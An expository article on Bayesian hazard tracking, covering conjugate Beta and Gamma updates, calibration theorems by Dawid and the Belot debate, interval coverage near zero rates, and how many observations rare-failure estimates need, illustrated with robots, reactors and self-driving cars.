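# Bayesian hazard tracking and calibrated caution

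## What a Bayesian hazard tracker does and what it is supposed to deliver

A Bayesian hazard tracker is a procedure that keeps a probability distribution over how often a hazard strikes, and updates it by Bayes' theorem after every occasion on which the hazard could have struck. An agent that uses one, such as a robot, an animal or the operator of a power plant, takes more risks as the distribution shifts towards low rates and fewer as it shifts towards high ones. The procedure is appealing because nobody has to tell the agent in advance how dangerous its surroundings are. The agent starts from a guess and corrects it with experience. Whether it ends up with the right amount of caution depends on conditions that updating alone does not guarantee.

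### Hazards, exposures and failures

The hazard rate is the probability of a failure per exposure, or the expected number of failures per unit of time. An exposure is one occasion when the hazard could have caused a failure, such as one crossing, one mile or one hour. Reliability engineers use a narrower definition. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, gives "hazard rate" and "force of mortality" as other names for the instantaneous failure rate. This is the probability that a non-repairable item fails within the next short interval, given that it has not failed so far, divided by the length of the interval as that length shrinks to zero. The rate may rise or fall as the item ages, but the standard trackers assume it is constant, so there is only one unknown number to estimate.

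A rate per unit of time differs from a probability. *Risk, Failure Probability, and Failure Rate* (Adams, 2017), a short NASA engineering note, illustrates the difference with land in a "100-year floodplain", where floods come at a rate of 0.01 a year. The probability of at least one flood in ten years is 1 − e⁻⁰·¹, or 9.52%. Treating each year as a separate exposure with a 1% chance of flooding gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.56%. The two methods nearly agree when failures are rare, and a tracker can use whichever suits its records.

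A recoverable failure leaves the agent able to act and learn. A trap is a failure from which the agent cannot recover, so it can experience at most one. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) models an underwater vehicle that inspects and cleans the mooring chains of floating wind turbines. A failed cleaning is recoverable, because the vehicle can try again or move on to the next chain. The vehicle also has a very low probability of falling into a trap by wrecking the chain or itself, after which the engineers would probably revise the vehicle or the mission. Engineers can therefore estimate how often cleaning fails by counting failures, but they can't do the same for wrecks. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) makes the more general point that engineers normally redesign a robot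 after a catastrophe, which makes the old failure data obsolete, so the usable data effectively never include a catastrophe.

### Failures per exposure

Suppose a robot makes the same crossing again and again. Each crossing ends in failure with an unknown probability p, the same every time, and for a given p the outcome of one crossing has no influence on the next. Before the first crossing the tracker needs a prior, which is a distribution over the values that p might have. The usual choice is the Beta distribution with parameters a and b, both positive. Its mean is a/(a + b) and its density is proportional to

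pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

Now the robot makes n crossings and fails on k of them. For a given p, the probability of exactly that sequence is pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, with one factor of p for every failure and one factor of 1 − p for every safe crossing. Bayes' theorem instructs the tracker to multiply the prior density by this probability and then rescale the product so that its total comes to one. In the multiplication the exponents simply add:

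pᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁺ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁻¹

This is again a Beta distribution, with parameters a + k and b + n − k. It is the posterior, the distribution after the tracker has taken the observations into account, and it serves as the prior for the next observations. The calculation is called the Beta-Bernoulli update, because a trial with two outcomes is a Bernoulli trial. It adds one to a for each failure and one to b for each safe crossing.

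The mean of the posterior is (a + k)/(a + b + n), and a little rearrangement shows where it comes from:

(a + k)/(a + b + n) = [(a + b)/(a + b + n)] × [a/(a + b)] + [n/(a + b + n)] × [k/n]

The right-hand side is a weighted average of the prior mean a/(a + b) and the observed frequency k/n. The weights are proportional to a + b for the prior mean and to n, the number of real exposures, for the observed frequency. The prior therefore affects the mean as if it were a past record of a failures and b safe exposures. Statisticians call these imaginary observations pseudo-counts, and they need not be whole numbers.

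Pseudo-counts represent both the agent's first guess at the hazard and how firmly the agent holds it, which a single figure could not do. The priors Beta(0.1, 9.9), Beta(1, 99) and Beta(10, 990) all have a mean of 0.01. If the first crossing fails, the mean rises to 0.10 under Beta(0.1, 9.9), to 0.0198 under Beta(1, 99), and to only 0.011 under Beta(10, 990).

The prior also keeps the tracker from estimating a hazard's probability as zero, which the plain frequency k/n does after any run without failures, however short. Adams lists a common remedy, the Jeffreys prior Beta(0.5, 0.5), which statisticians use when they have little prior information. It turns the estimate into (k + 0.5)/(n + 1), which is about 0.005 after 100 safe exposures. Practitioners can choose a better prior where records exist. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) teaches Bayesian inference with a prior of Beta(0.957,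 190) for the probability that a piece of equipment fails to start on demand. In pseudo-counts, that is slightly less than one failure in about 191 demands.

The same update has a second form, which psychologists will recognise. Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026), in *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, studied a task in which people repeatedly choose between two buttons, one of which pays off more often. They prove that the mean of a Beta-Bernoulli learner in this task follows a Rescorla–Wagner rule, the standard model of learning by prediction error:

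new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

In the Bayesian version of the rule, the learning rate shrinks with every trial instead of staying constant as it does in the classic version. With a Beta(1, 99) prior, it falls from 1/101 at the first crossing to 1/1000 at the nine-hundredth. After many crossings, each new one therefore changes the estimate very little, which is an advantage as long as the hazard stays the same.

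### Failures per unit of time

Some hazards do not come in separate trials. A reactor runs continuously and now and then loses its outside power supply. Here the natural unknown is a rate r of failures per unit of time, and if failures arrive independently at a constant rate, the probability of k of them in a time t follows the Poisson distribution, (rt)ᵏe⁻ʳᵗ/k!. The matching prior is the Gamma distribution with parameters a and b, which has mean a/b and a density proportional to

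rᵃ⁻¹e⁻ᵇʳ

When the tracker multiplies the two, the factors tᵏ and k! do not involve r and drop out in the rescaling. What remains is

rᵃ⁺ᵏ⁻¹e⁻⁽ᵇ⁺ᵗ⁾ʳ

and this is a Gamma distribution with parameters a + k and b + t. The tracker adds the failures to a and the elapsed time to b. Zhao and colleagues carry the derivation through to the posterior mean, which is once more a weighted average:

(a + k)/(b + t) = [b/(b + t)] × [a/b] + [t/(b + t)] × [k/t]

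The parameter b can be interpreted as a length of time, because the agent trusts the prior rate a/b as much as it would trust a rate observed over a period b. Once t is much longer than b, the prior hardly matters and the estimate is close to the observed rate k/t.

The NRC's prior for losing outside power is Gamma(1.58, 43.96), with time in years of reactor operation. This is equivalent to 1.58 losses in about 44 years, or a mean rate of 0.036 a year. If a plant then runs for ten years without a loss, the mean falls to 1.58/53.96, or 0.029. If it has one loss in those ten years, the mean rises to 0.048. Years without a loss still count as evidence because they add to the denominator.

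Aguirre, Atasoy Bingöl and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Decentralized Decision-making for Multi-Robot Systems*, tested a close relative of this update in a simulated swarm of 50 robots that had to find the safer of two areas. Each robot keeps two numbers per area, a count of hazardous events and the sum of the waiting times before them. The standard prior was deliberately pessimistic. It was equivalent to two events in 4,000 time steps, or one every 2,000, when the true rates lay between one every 10,000 and one every 20,000. A robot sets the length of its visits by its estimate of the time between events, so with this prior it makes short visits at first and lengthens them as it learns. The swarm consistently picked the safer area, and did so faster and more safely than robots following a simple rule of thumb. Unlike in the Gamma-Poisson scheme, the robots record a waiting time only when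 an event ends it, and Aguirre and colleagues accept that their method may underestimate the true time between events. The robots also survive every event, so the simulation contains no traps.

### A robot with a short cut

In a simple example, a robot has to cross a site many times and can take either a long, safe route or a short, risky one. The short route saves 1 unit per crossing, but a failure on it loses 50 units, after which the robot can carry on. If the hazard rate of the short route is p, the expected gain from a crossing is 1 − 50p, which is positive as long as p is below 1/50, or 0.02. This is the risk threshold, the hazard rate above which the action's expected loss is greater than its benefit.

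The robot does not know p, but its expected gain from the next crossing depends only on the mean of its beliefs about p, since the average of 1 − 50p is 1 minus 50 times the average of p. So the robot considers only the next crossing, and takes the short route if the posterior mean is below 0.02 and goes round otherwise. It starts from the prior Beta(1, 99).

| Experience so far | Distribution | Mean hazard rate | Expected failure cost of the next crossing | Choice |
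|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Beta(1, 99) | 0.0100 | 0.50 | Short route |
| A failure on the first crossing | Beta(2, 99) | 0.0198 | 0.99 | Short route |
| Failures on the first two crossings | Beta(3, 99) | 0.0294 | 1.47 | Long way round |
| 100 safe crossings | Beta(1, 199) | 0.0050 | 0.25 | Short route |
| 100 safe crossings, then two failures | Beta(3, 199) | 0.0149 | 0.74 | Short route |

One early failure takes the robot to the edge of the threshold, but it continues. A second failure in a row stops it. The same two failures would not stop a robot with 100 safe crossings behind it, which seems reasonable because that robot has much stronger evidence that the route is fairly safe.

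The posterior depends only on the number of failures and safe crossings, not their order, so two failures followed by 100 safe crossings would also give the last row's Beta(3, 199) and a mean below the threshold. But a robot that fails on its first two crossings never makes the next 100, so the order of events still affects what data it collects.

The underwater vehicle of Zhao and colleagues behaves similarly but has more options. At one chain in a simulated mission, it had eight possible plans for the rest of the job. Before its first cleaning attempt, all eight met the mission's requirements, including at most a 5% probability of catastrophic failure. Seven plans still met them after one failed attempt, and only five after two. Each failure worsened the estimate for the remaining attempts and used up energy. The vehicle switched to less ambitious plans along the way and cleaned the chain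 on the third attempt.

### Estimates, probabilities and caution

People who say a tracker "works" may mean that its estimate is accurate, that its probabilities are calibrated, or that the agent is cautious to the right degree. One of these can be true without the others.

An estimate is accurate if it is close to the true hazard rate. Accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for acting well. Suppose the short route's true hazard rate is 0.019 and the robot's estimate is 0.021. The error is tiny, but it makes the robot take the long route and forgo a small expected gain of 0.05 per crossing. If the true rate is 0.001 and the estimate is 0.015, the estimate is fifteen times too high, but the robot still makes the right choice. Aguirre and colleagues gave their swarm a task that tolerates even more error, because a robot that overestimates the danger in both areas can still rank them correctly.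 The robot deciding whether to take the short route has to compare a rate with a fixed threshold, so an overestimate can lead it to choose wrongly.

A tracker is calibrated if its stated probabilities match frequencies, so that about 2% of the cases to which it gives a 2% probability of failure end in failure. A more formal treatment is needed to specify exactly what must match what, and when Bayesian updating ensures that it does. Calibration is a property of many cases taken together, so a calibrated tracker can still be far off on each one. For example, a site might have many short routes, half with a hazard rate of 0.002 and half with a rate of 0.028. A tracker that cannot tell the two kinds apart gives every route a failure probability of 0.015. This is perfectly calibrated over the whole site, because 1.5% of first crossings fail, but it is wrong for every route. Since 0.015 is below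 the threshold, the tracker sends the robot over all the routes, including the more hazardous half, where each crossing loses 0.4 units on average.

Calibrated caution means taking a risk when, and only when, the true hazard makes it worth taking. On the same site, a robot with calibrated caution would use the safe half of the short routes, gaining 0.9 units on each crossing, and go round everywhere else. Averaged over all routes, it would earn 0.45 units a trip, against 0.25 for the robot that trusts the calibrated 0.015. The second robot reasons correctly, because crossing is its best choice if it can't tell the routes apart and considers only the next trip. But calibrated caution is a more demanding standard than good reasoning from the available evidence, because it judges the action by the true hazard. No agent with limited evidence will meet this standard every time, but a hazard tracker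 should bring the agent close to it, without erring systematically towards too much or too little caution.

Ostwald and colleagues divide their model learner into three parts, which help to locate such misses: a belief state (the distribution), a function that values each available option given that belief, and a decision function that picks the option with the highest value. For the robot, these are the Beta distribution, the comparison of 1 with 50 times the mean, and the choice of route. An error can enter at any of the three, or earlier, through the experience available for updating the belief state.

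### The argument for the tracker

The case for relying on a Bayesian hazard tracker can now take the form of an argument with six premises.

1. The prior and the model fit the world.
2. Enough evidence arrives.
3. The agent keeps observing the hazard.
4. The agent survives to learn.
5. The hazard rate is stable, or the model accounts for its changes.
6. The decision rule turns the agent's belief into the right action.
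7. Therefore the agent comes to take the risks that are worth taking and to decline the rest, which is to say that its caution is calibrated.

The argument is plausible, and its advocates can fairly say that the mathematics supports much of it. If the crossings are independent trials with one fixed p, and the robot makes a great many of them, the weight on the prior shrinks towards zero and the posterior mean converges to the true rate. A robot that compares the true rate with the correct threshold chooses correctly. This short version leaves out assumptions that are stated in the premises.

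The prior has to allow for the true hazard rate without giving too much weight to a mistaken guess, and the model has to describe how failures actually occur. The Beta-Bernoulli update treats all crossings as alike, so it cannot represent a route that is safe when dry and dangerous when wet. The tracker also needs enough evidence. A hazard rate of 0.02 produces one failure in 50 crossings on average, so a robot may have to make many decisions before it has enough data to judge which side of the threshold the rate is on.

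An agent's choices can determine whether it keeps getting evidence. They don't in the button task of Ostwald and colleagues, where the two payoff probabilities always add up to one, so either button is equally informative about both. But the robot learns nothing about the short route by going round, so if it avoids the hazard, it also stops learning about it. To keep learning, an agent must also survive what it observes. In the example, the robot loses 50 units after a failure and continues. If a failure destroyed the robot, it could never add one to its count, and its estimate of the hazard would only go down for as long as it existed.

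Stability matters because the update gives old and recent crossings equal weight. If the hazard rate can shift, the model needs a change rate, which is the probability per step that the hazard rate takes a new value. The decision rule has to be right as well as the belief. The robot's threshold of 0.02 is correct only if a failure means a loss of 50 units, and because the robot looks only one crossing ahead, it ignores any value in the information a crossing provides.

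## When a stated hazard probability counts as calibrated

Whether a tracker's 2% hazard probability matches the hazard's frequency depends on which cases the operator counts. The operator can count across many environments or across many exposures in a single environment, and the two frequencies can differ.

### Calibration averaged over many sites

Suppose that there are many sites, that each site's hazard rate p is a random draw from some distribution, and that the tracker uses this same distribution as its prior. Let D be the record of crossings at a site so far, and let Q be the probability of failure that the tracker states for the next crossing after seeing D. Since the prior and the model are both right, Q is also a frequency. Among all the sites that produce the record D, a fraction Q fail on the next crossing, because this is the quantity that Bayes' theorem calculates. Now collect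 all the records after which the tracker states the same probability q. Each of them leads to failure with frequency q, so the whole collection does too:

P(failure | Q = q) = E[P(failure | D) | Q = q] = E[Q | Q = q] = q

The proof works even if the record at every site is short, and for any prior that the true rates follow. It also works if the robot uses D to decide whether to cross. Those decisions drop some records from the collection, but the remaining ones still have the right frequency. A robot or a fox can therefore be calibrated about a hazard and still be too cautious.

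The same reasoning applies to intervals. *Bayes is calibrated by construction*, a page in the documentation for the statistical programming language Stan, describes a version that programmers can simulate. They draw a "true" value from the prior, generate data from that value, and find where it ranks among draws from the posterior. If all ranks are equally likely, a 90% posterior interval contains the true value 90% of the time. This is a good way to catch errors in the calculation, but it can't catch a wrong prior, because the simulation draws its true values from that same prior.

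### One site with a fixed rate

A robot that works at a single site faces one value of p. If it keeps crossing whatever happens, its posterior mean after n crossings differs from p, on average, by

[(a + b)/(a + b + n)] × [a/(a + b) − p]

The estimate's average error at a site is the weight on the prior multiplied by the error of the prior mean. With a Beta(1, 99) prior at a site where p is 0.03, the estimate starts 0.02 too low and is still 0.01 too low, on average, after 100 crossings. At a site where p is 0.002, it starts 0.008 too high. If the rates follow Beta(1, 99), these errors average to zero over all sites, but the estimate at any one site is still biased unless that site's rate equals the prior mean.

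About 13.5% of the sites in such a world have a rate above the robot's risk threshold of 0.02, and the robot starts by taking the short route at all of them. A company with a thousand sites might accept this because the policy benefits it overall, despite losses at the bad sites, but someone who lives next to a bad site has less reason to be satisfied with the average.

### A prior that does not match the world

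The averaging argument fails if the rates come from a distribution other than the robot's prior. Suppose they follow Beta(1, 19), with a mean of 0.05, while the robot assumes Beta(1, 99). After 20 safe crossings, the robot's posterior is Beta(1, 119), and it states a failure probability of 1/120, or 0.0083. The correct posterior is Beta(1, 39), which gives 1/40, or 0.025. The threshold of 0.02 lies between the two, so the robot crosses when it should not. It calculates an expected gain of 0.58 units from the next crossing, but the crossing actually loses 0.25 units on average.

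This situation is common in a Beta(1, 19) world, where the probability of 20 safe crossings in a row is 19/39, so 487 sites in 1,000 would get that far. The robot's figure implies about four failures on the next crossing at those sites, but there would be about twelve, even though the robot calculated its figure correctly from its prior.

| Safe crossings so far | Robot's stated probability | Correct probability | Robot's choice | Right choice |
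|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0100 | 0.0500 | Short route | Long way round |
| 20 | 0.0083 | 0.0250 | Short route | Long way round |
| 31 | 0.0076 | 0.0196 | Short route | Short route |
| 100 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 | Short route | Short route |
| 1,000 | 0.00091 | 0.00098 | Short route | Short route |

After 31 safe crossings the robot chooses correctly, although its stated probability is still less than half what it should be. Experience shrinks the error, but in the meantime the robot makes worse choices because its prior is wrong.

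### Dawid's theorem

Bayesians have a stronger result that applies to a single sequence of forecasts and requires neither a constant hazard nor independent exposures. Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), considered a forecaster who knows all the outcomes so far and each day gives a probability for some event of the following day, such as rain. The forecaster is coherent, which here means that all the forecasts come from conditioning one probability distribution on what has happened. Someone else then picks a set of test days. They can use any rule that settles whether a day belongs to the set before that day's outcome is known, such as "days with a forecast near 2%" or "days that follow a failure".

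The theorem is that, as the number of test days grows without limit, the difference between the proportion of those days on which the event occurs and the average forecast for them tends to zero, with probability one under the forecaster's own distribution. A coherent forecaster is therefore certain that their forecasts will be calibrated in the long run.

The proof is short. Let the error on a test day be the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast. Given everything that has happened before, the forecaster expects this error to be zero on average. Dawid divides the error on the nth test day by n and adds up the results. The variance of an outcome that is either 0 or 1 is at most 1/4, so the variance of the sum is never more than

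(1/4) × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/24

Each step in this running sum has mean zero given the past, and the total variance stays bounded, so the sum converges with probability one by the martingale convergence theorem. By Kronecker's lemma, the plain average of the errors therefore tends to zero.

The theorem guarantees calibration only under the forecaster's own distribution, which may be wrong. A robot that is certain its hazard rate is exactly 0.001 is coherent and certain of being calibrated. If the true rate is 0.01, it will go on failing ten times as often as it predicts. This does not contradict the theorem, because the robot gave such a history a probability of zero. Oakes (1985) showed that for any forecaster one can construct a world in which the true chance of the event depends on the forecast and never equals it. For example, a forecast of 0.01 could always go with a true chance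 of 0.51. A bridge doesn't respond to a robot's forecasts in this way, although an opponent might.

Dawid also identified conditions under which the certainty is justified. If the forecaster's model includes the true process, the data can identify the parameters, and the prior excludes no region of their possible values, then under weak technical conditions the forecasts approach the true probabilities and are calibrated. These conditions amount to the tracker's first premise, that the prior and the model fit the world. The theorem assumes this premise, so it can't be used to support it.

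A good calibration record is weak evidence for the premise too. Dawid gives the example of a forecaster who assumes independent trials with a constant probability and starts from a uniform prior. If the observed frequency converges to a limit, the forecaster's predictions converge to the same limit and pass the simple test, even if the trials are not independent. Suppose the short route is wet on a quarter of crossings, with a hazard rate of 0.054, and otherwise dry, with a rate of 0.002, so the overall rate is 0.015. A robot that ignores the weather will eventually state 0.015 every time and look well calibrated, while losing 1.7 units on an average wet crossing. The failure shows only when someone tests the wet crossings separately, which Dawid's rules for choosing test days allow.

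Dawid found his own theorem troubling, because real forecasters are often miscalibrated and no sensible forecaster is certain of being calibrated. But a forecaster who notices that it rains on only 20% of the days given a 30% chance, and starts saying 20% instead, is incoherent, because the 30% was supposed to take the past record into account already. Joseph Kadane was less worried. In a comment published with Dawid's paper, he pointed out that coherence only requires a person's beliefs to be consistent with each other. Someone who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day is coherent, and other people need not agree.

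The problem is easier to tolerate in a machine. Dawid observed that people use a constructed statistical system only tentatively, and modify or discard it when its predictions clearly conflict with the facts. Engineers can treat a hazard tracker the same way. But then the engineers decide when the tracker has gone wrong, and its own updating can't make that decision for them.

### Belot's charge of immodesty

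In *Bayesian Orgulity* ("orgulity" is an old word for pride), the philosopher Gordon Belot (2013) turned this kind of worry into an objection to Bayesianism as a theory of rationality. He considers an agent who sees an endless sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the whole sequence has some property. If 1 stands for a failure and 0 for a safe crossing, the property might be that the failures eventually stop for good.

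1. No finite record settles the question. However many failures there have been, they may have stopped, and however long the safe run, another failure may come.
2. An agent may therefore reasonably be open-minded, in the sense that after any record, some continuation would raise its probability for the property to at least one half and another would bring it below one half.
3. For an open-minded agent there are sequences that make it change its mind for ever, and such sequences are typical.
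4. A coherent agent must nevertheless give probability zero to the set of sequences on which it fails to reach the truth.
5. It is unreasonable to require certainty of success at a task where failure is typical.
6. So Bayesianism makes a kind of arrogance compulsory.

"Typical" is a topological term here. A set of sequences is meagre if it is made up of countably many pieces, each so thin that any finite record has a continuation that rules out the whole piece. A set is typical if everything outside it is meagre. Belot shows that the sequences that defeat an open-minded agent are typical. He constructs them by alternating, without end, between continuations that raise the agent's probability above one half and continuations that lower it below. He grants that every other method of open-minded guessing also fails on typical sequences, but objects that only the Bayesian has to be certain of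 not meeting one.

Belot imagines an agent who forecasts snow each day. He groups the days by whether the forecast is at least one half. Every Bayesian forecaster is certain of being calibrated in both groups but fails to be on typical sequences, such as those where it snows on exactly the days when the forecast is below one half.

The published replies dispute different steps. Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds* (2015), questions whether open-mindedness in Belot's sense is generally desirable. No prior can be open-minded about every property, and closing one's mind is often sensible. For example, a hazard tracker with a Beta prior assigns probability zero to a hazard rate of exactly zero, so from the start it assigns probability 1 to failures never stopping for good if the crossings continue. This is harmless if the hazard is real and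 constant, but it is a serious fault if a repair might remove the hazard, though a better model would correct it. Huttegger adds that agents learn only from finite records, and that infinite sequences are an idealisation of very long ones.

Huttegger also denies that topology should constrain probability, and Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues support this point with a coin example in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences* (2018). The sequences in which the frequency of heads tends to one half form a meagre set, so an agent who may never be certain of a meagre set could not accept the law of large numbers for a fair coin. A stricter rule, that every meagre set must get probability zero, would require the agent to be certain that observed frequencies will forever swing between values near 0 and values near 1. This objection seems decisive against both rules, but Nielsen and Stewart reply in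 *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (2019) that Belot endorses neither and that there is a more compelling version of his argument.

Other replies change the theory of probability. Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, notes that the forced certainty depends on countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite list of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their probabilities. A Bayesian who doesn't accept that rationality requires this rule can doubt that the truth will emerge. Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, accepts the argument against agents with a single prior and treats it as a reason to use a set of priors. Huttegger (2022), in *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth*, later conceded that standard probability theory can't adequately represent hypotheses that remain forever beyond the reach of finite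 evidence, and proposed a nonstandard framework for them.

Belot's charge matters less for hazard tracking than Dawid's simpler problem of a wrong model that the tracker has no means of doubting. Estimating a constant hazard rate is, by Belot's own account, easy if the prior leaves out no region of rates. Many practical questions about hazards, such as whether more than three of the next 1,000 crossings will fail, are also easy, because a finite record answers them. Zaffora Blando (2024) proves in *Pride and Probability* that for such questions, and for any quantity that finite data can approximate ever more closely, an agent whose prior gives every finite record some probability reaches the truth on every sequence. She also finds that typical failure occurs for some questions in every sufficiently complex class, but an engineer will rarely need to answer questions of that kind.

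### Intervals when the true rate is near zero

A tracker can also state a bound, for example that p is below some value with 95% probability. This is a one-sided credible interval. Frequentist statisticians judge such a bound by its coverage, which is how often it lies at or above the true rate across many repetitions of the same experiment at one fixed rate. The proof about averages shows that coverage averages 95% over rates drawn from the prior. It doesn't give the coverage at any particular rate, which can be far from 95% when the rate is near zero.

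With the Beta(1, 99) prior, 100 crossings without a failure give a Beta(1, 199) posterior, whose 95% upper bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/199), or 0.0149. The usual exact frequentist bound is the highest failure rate at which 100 safe crossings would still have at least a 5% probability. It solves (1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives 0.0295. The robot's threshold of 0.02 lies between the two, so only the Bayesian bound supports taking the short route. The 99 imaginary safe crossings in the prior account for nearly all the difference between the bounds.

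| True hazard rate | Coverage of the Bayesian bound | Coverage of the frequentist bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.010 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.015 | 78% | 100% |
| 0.030 | 81% | 95% |
| 0.050 | 56% | 96% |

These figures are for 100 crossings, with the bound recalculated for each possible number of failures. Coverage changes in jumps because failures come in whole numbers. Even with no failures the Bayesian bound is 0.0149, so it is never too low at a site with a smaller rate. It covers the true rate 95% of the time across the whole population, but all its misses come from the roughly 23% of sites with higher rates, where it covers the true rate only 78% of the time on average.

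The frequentist bound covers the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is, and requires no prior. But it is very conservative at safe sites. If the true rate is 0.001, the lowest possible bound after 100 crossings is almost thirty times the true rate.

A two-sided credible interval can instead fail by excluding very low hazard rates. If it leaves out 2.5% of the posterior at each end, it runs from 0.00013 to 0.018 after 100 safe crossings, and any failures move it upwards. At a site with a rate of 0.0001, this nominal 95% interval therefore never contains the true rate after 100 crossings. This is harmless for a robot deciding whether to cross, because the excluded rates are too low to matter.

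### Checking calibration when failures are rare

Kadane objected that no finite run of outcomes can contradict a claim about the infinite long run. Anyone who checks a tracker therefore has to decide how large a mismatch to tolerate, and will sometimes decide wrongly. This is a small problem for common events. If a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of 1,000 days and the true frequency is 20%, it will rain on about 200 days instead of 300, a gap that chance alone would hardly ever produce.

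Suppose a tracker's stated hazard rate is 0.001 but the true rate is 0.003. In 1,000 exposures, the expected number of failures is then three rather than one. There is still a 20% chance of at most one failure, which would seem to confirm the stated rate. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%, an inspector can reject the stated rate only if there are at least four failures. That happens 1.9% of the time if the rate is 0.001 and only 35% of the time if it is 0.003, so the inspector will usually miss a hazard three times as high as stated.

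An error of 0.002 is invisible on a plot of forecasts against frequencies, where both axes run from 0 to 1, but it can still reverse a decision. If the short route saves 1 unit and a failure loses 500, the route is worth taking only when the probability of failure is below 0.002. A robot that estimates 0.001 when the true rate is 0.003 expects to gain half a unit per crossing but loses half a unit on average.

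More crossings help. With 5,000, rejecting the stated rate after ten failures gives a false alarm 3% of the time and detects the threefold error 93% of the time. Few robots make 5,000 crossings at one site, so the inspector would probably have to combine records from several robots or sites. The combined record only tests the average, so a tracker that is too optimistic at some sites and too pessimistic at others could pass. The inspector can find such errors only by testing groups of crossings separately, such as the wet ones. But at a rate of 0.001, the 5,000 crossings contain only about five failures to divide among the groups.

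## How many observations a hazard estimate needs

A shortage of failures limits the tracker as much as it limits the inspector who checks it. The second premise of the argument for the tracker is that it receives enough evidence. How much is enough depends on the task. An agent may need to measure a hazard rate, show that the rate is below some limit, or only tell a safe route from a dangerous one.

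### Failures and precision

After k failures in a time t, the tracker's Gamma posterior has mean (a + k)/(b + t) and standard deviation √(a + k)/(b + t). Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the relative error of the estimate:

relative standard deviation = 1/√(a + k)

Observation time cancels out of the relative standard deviation, so only failures, whether observed or assumed in the prior, reduce it. Under the NRC's prior for losing outside power, Gamma(1.58, 43.96), the relative standard deviation is 80%. Ten years without a loss leave it at 80%, while a single loss reduces it to 62%. The Beta distribution follows nearly the same rule when failures are rare.

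*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report on testing self-driving cars, calculates how many failures it takes to estimate a failure rate to within 20% with 95% confidence. With k failures, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 1/√k of the rate. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard deviations to either side, so 1.96/√k has to equal 0.2, which gives 96 failures. This number is the same for every hazard, but rarer hazards take longer to produce 96 failures. A robot with a hazard rate of 0.02 would need about 4,800 crossings. Cars as safe as American drivers were in 2013 would have to drive very long distances.

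| Event | Rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed for about 96 events |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 125 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 51 million |

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticises RAND's mileage figures for relying on the normal approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This would be a serious fault in a calculation based on three crashes, but it matters little with 96. Kalra and Paddock recommend the approximation only when they expect more than 30 failures.

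The robot at the short route needs less precision, because it only has to know whether the rate is above or below 0.02. Suppose the true rate is 0.015 and the robot, starting from Beta(1, 99), keeps crossing whatever happens. After 1,000 crossings, there is still about an 8% chance that its estimate is above 0.02. After 4,000, the chance is below 1%.

### What the convergence theorems guarantee

Posterior consistency means that the posterior concentrates around the true hazard rate as observations accumulate. This is easy to prove for the Beta distribution. The posterior variance is at most 1/[4(a + b + n + 1)], which shrinks to zero as n grows. The posterior mean approaches the observed frequency k/n, which approaches the true rate p by the law of large numbers.

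The result requires independent exposures with the same p, and a prior that gives some probability to every interval around the true rate, however narrow. Every Beta prior meets the second condition. A prior that covers only rates below 0.01 does not meet it if the true rate is 0.02, and the tracker's estimate will then never converge to the true rate, no matter how much data it gets.

The Bernstein–von Mises theorem adds the speed of convergence and the shape of the posterior. For a single hazard rate, the posterior comes to resemble a normal distribution centred on k/n, with standard deviation

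√(p(1 − p)/n)

Quadrupling the number of exposures therefore halves the error. Freedman (1999), in *On the Bernstein–von Mises Theorem with Infinite-Dimensional Parameters*, summarises the theorem's conditions as many independent, identically distributed observations and a smooth model with finitely many parameters. The prior must also have a continuous, positive density at the true rate. Under these conditions, Bayesian and frequentist intervals nearly coincide, so the poor coverage of the Beta(1, 99) bound at a site with a rate of 0.015 would eventually rise to 95%. Freedman shows that the result can fail even in very simple models with infinitely many parameters. This could affect a tracker that learns an arbitrary curve relating hazard to wind speed, but not one that estimates a single number.

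The normal approximation can take many exposures to become accurate, because it requires a large expected number of failures, np, and not just a large n. The standard deviation in the theorem, relative to p, is about 1/√(np). If p is 0.001, 37% of records of 1,000 exposures contain no failure, and the posterior from such a record can peak at zero instead of forming a bell curve. The smoothness condition in *Bernstein-von Mises Theorem* (2025), a set of notes on the proof, covers only rates in the interior of the range, which excludes a rate of exactly zero. Both theorems also assume that observations continue, but the observations stop if the agent avoids the hazard.

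### Records without a failure

With no failures, the textbook normal interval runs from zero to zero, which is why *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), written for emergency physicians, rules out the usual approximations for such records. The exact frequentist bound still works, and for n safe exposures it solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is approximately 3/n, which is called the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who read of a complication rate of zero or who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure. They advised using it when there are more than 30 patients. At n = 30, the rule gives 0.100 and the exact bound is 0.095.

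After 1,000 safe exposures the rule gives 0.003. A tracker also states a mean, and here the choice of prior makes more difference.

| Prior | Posterior after 1,000 safe exposures | Mean | Upper 95% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1, 1) | Beta(1, 1001) | 0.0010 | 0.0030 |
| Jeffreys, Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Beta(0.5, 1000.5) | 0.0005 | 0.0019 |
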